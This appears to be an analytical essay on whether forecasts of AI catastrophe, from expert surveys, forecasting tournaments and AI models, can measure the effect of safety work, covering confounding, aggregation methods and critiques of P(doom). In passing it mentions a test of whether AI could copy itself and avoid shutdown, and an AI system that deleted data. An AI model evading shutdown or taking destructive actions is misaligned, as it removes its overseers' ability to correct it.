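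The error can also make a useless law look harmful. If governments pass the law mainly because a near miss has frightened them, most futures with the law are dangerous. Swapping the 80 and 20 percent in the example makes the same law appear to add 1.2 points of risk.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using AI-generated forecasts to trigger regulation. He explains that a decision-maker would ideally know how much each possible regulation would change the risk. Forecasts of those effects depend heavily on the details of the regulation, so he would instead ask how likely a disaster is if a company carries on as planned. A high probability shows that something should be done but not which action to take.

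Abaluck proposes that every forecast specify the event it assumes, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the AI model's required role. One example assumes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecaster then gives the probability that, by June 2029, an incident to which the model substantially contributed kills at least a million people. Requiring the model's contribution excludes unrelated epidemics. But a company that releases a model without safeguards may also be careless in other ways, so comparing this forecast with one for a safeguarded release could still overstate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

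The biorisk study has the same difficulty. If AI can match top virologists by early 2026, AI is probably progressing quickly overall, and some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may come from its other abilities. When experts imagined major economies requiring DNA screening, some may have changed only the screening rules, while others may have also imagined governments that were better at spotting outbreaks. The problem is larger in the Delphi study, because its second future is defined as one where organisations and governments try harder.

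Question writers can reduce the problem by describing how the safeguard comes about. They could ask experts to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the screening law takes effect, so that attitudes to AI risk play no part. Futures with and without the law would then differ only because of the law, and the difference between an expert's two forecasts would be their estimate of its effect. But the question is more artificial, and experts still have to predict how companies and attackers would respond.

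### Bundled safeguards and obliging answers

The 0.4 percent in the biorisk study is the estimated risk with private weights, protection against jailbreaks and DNA screening all in place, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. If screening alone would have stopped most attackers, an AI company that attributed the 0.85-point reduction to its own safeguards would be taking credit for what DNA suppliers did.

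The Delphi study goes further and doesn't name any measures. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers without meaning much even to experts. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent is therefore an average over unspecified policies, and no company or government could claim that reduction by carrying out a particular plan. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which mitigations would work.

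Another reason for caution is that people who see both questions know which answer ought to be lower. An expert who doubts that modest efforts would help may still give a slightly lower answer for the case with safeguards, to be consistent or to avoid seeming hopeless. In the Delphi study, average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts may believe that sensible policies help about equally with weapons, privacy and unemployment, or they could have habitually taken off about half a point whenever a question mentioned mitigations.

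Researchers could avoid this by showing each question to a different, randomly chosen group, but they would lose the main advantage of pairing. If opinions varied as much as those of the 77 forecasters, researchers would need roughly 190 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one in the biorisk study, which had 68 participants in total. An easier check would be to keep the pairs and add a safeguard that could not plausibly work. If experts lowered their risk estimates for that one too, researchers would know roughly how much to discount the other reductions.

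## How much catastrophe estimates vary

A fall in someone's estimate is evidence of safety progress only if the estimate would have stayed the same without the safety work. Estimates also differ because people define catastrophe differently, disagree about AI, react to the wording of a question, or combine a group's answers in different ways. Several of these effects are much larger than the 0.85 percentage point reduction that biosecurity experts credited to safeguards.

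### What the best-known figures refer to

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a figure of 25 percent a year earlier, in an interview covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

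The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives far lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts last estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
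| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | "We all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date | About 50% |
| Median panel expert | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | To the end of 2050 | 2% |

Amodei's 25 percent figure is the hardest to interpret. The interviewer asked for a P(doom), but Amodei disliked the term and mentioned neither extinction nor a date. He gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a mixed outcome, so his answer looks more like a rough division than a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) nevertheless quotes it as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

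It is also unclear whether Hubinger's figure allows for future safety work. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) presents it as the risk without proper safeguards, and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low. Axios doesn't mention the condition about safeguards, and the figure is close to a baseline only on Maxwell's reading.

Matching the definitions widens the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the panel's. The panel's 2 percent is for a lesser disaster over a period more than twice as long. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts thought AI was 4.5 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 as to cause extinction. If the same ratio holds for the panel, its estimate for extinction by 2050 is about 0.44 percent. Hubinger's figure is then more than 20 times the panel's, compared with five times before the adjustment.

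The lack of an end date for Irving's 50 percent can't explain the gap either. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would still mean a 20 percent chance by 2050. Irving would presumably put much more of the risk before 2050, since Reed reports from an interview that Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years. Definitions might therefore explain much of the difference between Amodei and the panel, but little or none of the difference between the panel and the other two.

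Irving says the 50 percent isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open. According to Axios, a 10 percent estimate from inside an AI lab can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Estimates this imprecise can't be used to measure small improvements. A safety measure that removed a twentieth of the hazard would lower a 50 percent probability to 48 percent, and nobody would revise an estimate of "about 50" for a change that small.

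### Experts against superforecasters

Public figures choose their own questions, so a better test of disagreement is to put the same question to many people. The Forecasting Research Institute did this from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and could revise their forecasts. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. (The two numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.)

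| Outcome caused by AI | Median of | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 200 times for 2030. This complicates scoring safety work year by year, because the proportional gap between the groups is larger in the near term.

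Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The results also depend on which experts are asked. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement unusually focused on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

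Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, and gave separate prizes for good explanations. Participants therefore had good reason to take each other seriously, yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

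The people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and those who are good at predicting superforecasters' opinions may not be any better at predicting whether humanity will go extinct.

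### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another forecasting project, in which 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The other eleven were "concerned" experts, who spent a median of 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

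The concerned group and the skeptics could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. They agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median estimates of 90 and 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

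The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between their estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

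The groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Part of the original gap was therefore about timing and which outcomes count. The groups could still value safety work differently, since a skeptic who expects the harm in a few centuries has far less reason to pay for a monitoring system now.

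The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, or 50,000 microdooms, over the eight weeks, and many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the arguments they had heard. If a company had introduced a new safeguard during that time, someone comparing surveys from before and after could have mistakenly credited it with the whole reduction. The skeptics' estimate, by contrast, is so low that removing the 0.1 points Gowers hoped mathematicians could remove would eliminate roughly all of it.

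### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

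The follow-up asked for odds and also gave examples of rare events, so it can't show how much of the fall came from each change. People asked for a percentage may lean towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and people shown a list of rare events may lean towards enormous denominators. Experts and superforecasters think about probabilities more often and would probably change their answers less. But the organisers tested only the public, and even an effect a thousandth as large would be a 600-fold difference.

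Readers can also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people think a 1 in 700 risk is larger than a 1 in 500 risk because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving the same statistic in several formats. For risks below 1 percent, a count out of a fixed number, such as 3 in 1,000, may be easier to follow than a decimal.

The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts, at least of AI progress. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50 percent chance?" and others in the form "how likely is it within 25 years?". A consistent forecaster's answers to both would lie on the same curve of probability over time. The form affected the answers for every event they asked about, and the researchers knew of no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate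 forecasts.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a similar tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent. Asking people about catastrophe in a survey may therefore raise their estimates.

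There is also a reason to distrust estimates that are very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a forecaster concludes from an argument that the risk of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, which was the superforecasters' median. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability is about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The forecaster may already have allowed for that chance, but one who hasn't could raise the estimate elevenfold by doing so, without learning anything new about AI.

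### Asking again later

The cleanest way to measure instability would be to ask the same people the same catastrophe question twice, a few weeks apart, when nothing relevant had happened in between. No such test seems to have been published. The adversarial collaboration is similar, but its participants debated between their first and second estimates.

In its first and eighth waves, the expert panel also estimated how likely AI was to reach various levels of importance, such as "technology of the decade" or "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38 to 53 percent. This comparison includes only experts who answered both times, so new panel members can't explain the rise. But people who expect AI to matter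 more don't necessarily think a catastrophe is more likely.

Experts' catastrophe estimates have, if anything, gone down. The tournament's AI experts put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity at 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. In 2026, the panel's experts answered nearly the same question with 2 and 5 percent. Their estimates were lower even though AI had advanced faster than forecasters expected and the panel considers catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid. Safety work might have lowered the risk, but a simpler explanation is that the institute recruited a different group of experts.

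### Forecasts from AI models

AI models could answer the same questions every day, which would tire human forecasters. On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which publishes AI-generated catastrophe forecasts. It reports the median answer from the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch's capability index, with at most one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

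The definition of catastrophe, which is close to the panel's, is an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause.

| Period | AI models, September 2026 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| To the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| To the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| To the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This fivefold range is much smaller than the differences among human forecasters. But agreement among these four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be, because only two companies made the models and they probably learned from much of the same text, including published forecasts by people.

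The published number can also change when the institute replaces a model. A median of 6 percent is the average of the two middle models' answers. If both answered 6 percent and a model that answered 1.5 percent replaced one of them, the median could drop to 3.75 percent. To tell a change in risk from a change of models, the institute would have to keep asking the old models for a while after adding new ones.

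The Outlook also links risk to capability. Each model forecasts the highest score on Epoch's index six months ahead, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. The institute then asks each model to assume a score that it had given a one in four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

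A factor of 1.42 is roughly half a doubling of the hazard, so safety work would need to achieve about half a halving to cancel it out. Few other published figures express a step in capability directly as a change in catastrophe probability. But this one comes from a conditional forecast, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra index points.

### Why a good forecasting record isn't enough

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute considers this some reason to trust AI forecasts of catastrophe. The result is good evidence that AI can forecast the kinds of events in the test, whose outcomes can be checked soon.

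Such tests provide little evidence about whether a rare event has a probability of 0.5 or 5 percent. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 0.47 percent scores 0.00002 and one of 4.7 percent scores 0.0022. If a more ordinary event does happen, forecasts of 70 and 60 percent score 0.09 and 0.16. The difference between the second pair of scores is about 30 times as large as between the first, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and still do well overall.

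A test made up only of rare events would have to be large. Suppose a forecaster gives many independent events a 0.47 percent chance each. To be 95 percent confident that the events aren't ten times as likely as forecast, a researcher would have to see about 63 of them fail to occur. Showing that the forecaster isn't overstating the chance tenfold would take more than 600 events. The researcher would then still have to assume that someone good at forecasting events such as dam failures is also good at forecasting an AI takeover.

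Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament didn't help settle who was right about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved so far. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on these, even though their long-term estimates of AI risk were far apart. Across individual participants, accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

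Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Experts did better on questions of this kind, but that doesn't show that their higher risk estimates are also more accurate, because someone can predict AI progress well and still misjudge how likely powerful AI is to kill people.

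*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the difficulty before the tournament began. Forecasting tournaments rely on quick feedback, but feedback on existential risk is slow, and there are few good proxies for the final outcome.

### How to average answers that differ a millionfold

Groups of forecasters usually publish one combined number, and the method of combining them matters most when the answers are far apart. Samotsvety (2024) gives an example for a danger unrelated to AI, an accidental chemical or biological disaster. Its three forecasters said 10, 2 and 0.8 percent. The mean is 4.3 percent and the median is 2 percent. Samotsvety reports 2.6 percent, which one gets by multiplying the three odds, taking the cube root and converting the result back into a probability.

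Estimates of AI catastrophe differ much more. Suppose five forecasters put the probability at 0.0001, 0.01, 0.4, 3 and 30 percent. The geometric mean in the table is the fifth root of the product of these five estimates.

| Method | Combined estimate | If the lowest answer falls tenfold | If the highest answer falls from 30% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
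| Geometric mean | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The mean is about 50 times the geometric mean. It depends mostly on the most worried person's estimate, so it would fall by two percentage points if that person alone changed their mind. The geometric mean is sensitive to the least worried person's estimate, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median is steadier because it doesn't depend on how extreme those two estimates are, but it would also stay the same if a new safeguard convinced only the most worried person.

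The tournament's organisers prefer medians, and on the questions that have since been resolved, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. But the mean is more appropriate for calculating expected lives saved. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 6.7 percent, and 6 points of that come from the one estimate of 30 percent. The mean is also better for measuring progress, because the reduction in the mean always equals the mean of the individual reductions, while the reduction in the median can differ from the median of the individual reductions.

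*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Its author surveyed 42 people on the probability that an AI beyond human control would cause a catastrophe. Asked directly, they gave an average of 23.2 percent, assuming that someone builds AI with general human-level ability. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gave 18.7 percent. The author then treated the spread of answers at each step as uncertainty about its true value, and got a best estimate of 1.6 percent.

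The last figure is low because a catastrophe needs every step to happen, so one very low probability makes the product very low. Most combinations of answers therefore give a small risk, and the essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. Even if that is right, the overall chance of catastrophe could be much higher than 1.6 percent. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 30 percent, the overall probability is about 15 percent, although the geometric mean is only 1.7 percent. The essay's method is more useful for its purpose of persuading funders to find out whether they live in a low-risk or high-risk world.

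### Are reductions steadier than levels?

The scale could still measure progress if forecasters disagree about the level of risk but agree on the proportion by which a safeguard lowers it. Such agreement is plausible because whatever makes a forecaster pessimistic should raise their estimates with and without the safeguard by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged.

The closest evidence from the 2022 tournament concerns AI capability rather than safeguards. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if a certain kind of AI arrives by 2070. The table compares their median estimates with the same people's estimates of AI-caused extinction without that assumption.

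| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AI can cheaply replace all human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World output in some year by 2070 is over 15% above its previous peak | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Superforecasters' and experts' unconditional estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of nine. Superforecasters thought that AI able to replace all human labour would make extinction 4.4 times as likely, and experts thought three times, so their multipliers differ by a factor of 1.5. If that AI is instead defined by economic output, the experts' multiplier drops to 1.5 and the gap between the groups' multipliers grows to a factor of three. Under both definitions, the groups disagree less about the multiplier than about the probability itself.

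Two biorisk estimates fit this pattern because their multipliers for AI's effect were closer together than the ranges around either level. But all these comparisons use group medians or central estimates, and a median can hide complete disagreement. To know whether the effect of safeguards is easier to agree on, researchers would need each person's answers with and without safeguards. The published results of the biorisk and Delphi studies give medians and averages for the safeguard questions, but not the spread of individual reductions. The tournament's individual forecasts are public, but it had no questions about safeguards.

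Forecasters may disagree somewhat about ratios too. In 2023, the skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about, among other things, how well society would respond to dangerous AI. A skeptic who assumes a good response has already counted much of the safety work in the baseline, and may think one more measure adds little. Some pessimists might also think it adds little, because they doubt any available method works on a superintelligence. Forecasters in between could then give the largest relative reductions.

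People tend to answer in round numbers, which also limits the ratios they can report. Someone who chooses between 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent can report that a safeguard halves the risk, but not that it removes a tenth of it.

Even if everyone in the 2023 project agreed that a measure would halve the risk of catastrophe, the median skeptic would estimate the reduction at about 600 microdooms and the median concerned participant at about 94,000.

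Researchers could measure the spread of ratios using an existing kind of study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* calculated each panel member's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk before taking the median. Researchers could likewise calculate each person's ratio of risk with a named safeguard to risk without it, and ask the same people both questions again a few months later. The institute has already begun collecting AI models' forecasts under different policy scenarios, though it calls these forecasts preliminary.

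## Objections to putting a probability on AI catastrophe

Forecasters could all give the same probability of catastrophe and still be guessing. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make this objection most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or having a good forecasting record, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

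### Counting, deriving and keeping score

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20 percent, but it would still be good enough for setting premiums. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence, or whether people would lose control of it.

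The law professor Tokson (2024) answers in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the separate parts of an AI catastrophe do have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. These precedents make a catastrophe easier to take seriously, but they hardly help in choosing between a probability of 0.1 percent and one of 10 percent.

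A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and no accepted theory predicts either.

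Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is little evidence that they can estimate small risks accurately. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it honestly. The other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If they answer different sets of questions, each needs about a hundred million forecasts before the honest one is 95 percent likely to have the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, each needs about a trillion.

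These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, and luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1 percent, and the rest could be dropped. A test of 1,000 questions is feasible, especially for AI forecasters, but its events would still be unlike an AI takeover.

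Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the guesses might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. That is reasonable in a debate about regulation, but for measuring progress, guesses that are too low are as bad as guesses that are too high.

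Their objection is narrower than their title might suggest. They consider it empirical, accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and see value in forecasting AI milestones. They also think risk forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and added that it may be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower risk. This matters for measuring safety work because a safeguard could, for example, reduce one risk but increase another by concentrating power in a few companies.

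### What a percentage seems to claim

In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent within a decade led several writers to object to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most people would take it for an expert estimate based on evidence, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made much the same complaint. Shendruk thought the figure sounded scientific and lent authority to a wild claim. Shendruk also described it as the chance of extinction by 2030, about six years earlier than Hubinger had said, which shows how easily people drop an estimate's conditions when they repeat it.

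Some people who give such numbers agree that the numbers have little basis. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that giving a percentage does not imply expertise. His post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a coin known to be fair with one that may be biased either way. Both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads, although we know much more about the first. A probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

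This is a good answer to the charge of false authority, but it makes progress harder to measure. If each coin lands heads once, the estimated chance of heads on the next flip stays at 50 percent for the fair coin. For the coin of unknown bias, it should rise to 67 percent if every possible bias seemed equally likely beforehand. Estimates of AI catastrophe are much more like those for the second coin, so they can move a long way on little evidence, even when nobody has made AI safer or more dangerous.

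### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to state a probability may still act as if they had one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, a $10 trillion loss at Jones's value per life. A government that rejects the safeguard because it costs too much is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below 0.2 percent. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't apply if the government had other reasons, such as doubting that the safeguard would work.

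Some decision rules work with less precise probabilities. Tokson favours maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Applied to every possible risk, maximin would require governments to spend heavily on defence against aliens. Tokson therefore applies it only to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, so using the rule still requires someone to judge which risks are nontrivial.

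Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) what range they have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They are saying which way a probability would move without stating the probability. Scoring a safeguard takes the same kind of judgment, plus an estimate of the size of the change.

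A risk can also be real even if nobody can estimate it well. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Marcus, who doesn't expect extinction any time soon, points out that we take precautions against a disaster caused by synthetic biology even though we can't put a precise probability on that either. This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk, but it doesn't make the estimates precise enough to measure small improvements.

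Avoiding numbers can also hide disagreement. Two people may both call a risk "very unlikely" when one means 5 percent and the other means one in a million. Numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a P(doom) of 15 percent as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, they could see that they disagreed with her.

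Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one in Hickman's own example. A person in the example puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the person would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the estimate after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. Nobody could have noticed this mistake if the person had only said "negligible" and "very unlikely".

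### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

Hickman also proposes tracking who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run. In the example, a second person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of the cyberattack at 80 percent. If the attack happens, anyone who had trusted the two people equally should now favour the second person's view of cyberattacks by 80 to 1. Whether they should also favour that person's view of catastrophe depends on how far the same beliefs produced both forecasts.

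Researchers can look for events where this connection is as close as possible. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions meant to be informative about AI risk. Researchers can also forecast smaller harms. The AI models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook also estimate the chance that AI will cause a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Harford likes this because such losses are observable and may be evidence about larger ones.

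We can learn about large asteroid impacts from small ones because both follow the same physics. But AI-assisted fraud that costs a billion pounds may have little in common with an AI system escaping human control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear.

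Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared them with 18 months of results. As in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to discount low estimates of risk that depend on AI improving slowly, but it doesn't help judge estimates that depend on safeguards working.

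Estimating a safeguard's effect also requires a conditional forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well AI's skill at ordinary forecasting questions carries over to conditional ones.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability mixes what a forecaster knows with what the forecaster doesn't. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping the two apart. Imagine a six-sided die with a star on one side and nothing on two others. The remaining three sides are hidden. The evidence can then be written as three shares that add up to one:

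- C, the support for a star, is 1/6.
- N, the support for no star, is 2/6.
- I, the ignorance, is 3/6.

Belief is C, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, which is 17 percent here. Plausibility is C + I, everything the evidence against the outcome does not rule out, which is 67 percent here. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), or 33 percent, which assumes that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. If each hidden side were equally likely to have a star or not, the probability would be 42 percent.

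Very different views about AI can produce the same probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who says 25 percent might have shares of 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and 0 for ignorance. Another might have 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which gives the same probability even though this forecaster has almost no evidence either way. Conversely, the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave probabilities that were 250 times apart, but they could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know.

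Lohn also shows how to combine estimates from two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. If an analyst considers each expert 30 percent reliable, the analyst multiplies the first expert's 15 percent for catastrophe and 85 percent against by 0.3, which gives 0.045 and 0.255, and assigns the remaining 0.70 to ignorance. The second expert's shares become 0.06, 0.24 and 0.70. Multiplying each of the first expert's shares by each of the second's gives nine products.

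| | Second: catastrophe (0.06) | Second: no catastrophe (0.24) | Second: ignorance (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: catastrophe (0.045)** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **First: no catastrophe (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe |
| **First: ignorance (0.70)** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, no catastrophe | 0.4900, ignorance |

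The products for catastrophe add up to 0.076, those against it to 0.408, and the conflicting ones to 0.026. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and divides everything else by 0.974 so that the shares add up to one again. This gives a combined belief of 7.8 percent and a plausibility of 58 percent. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, gives a belief of 7.6 percent and a plausibility of 59 percent.

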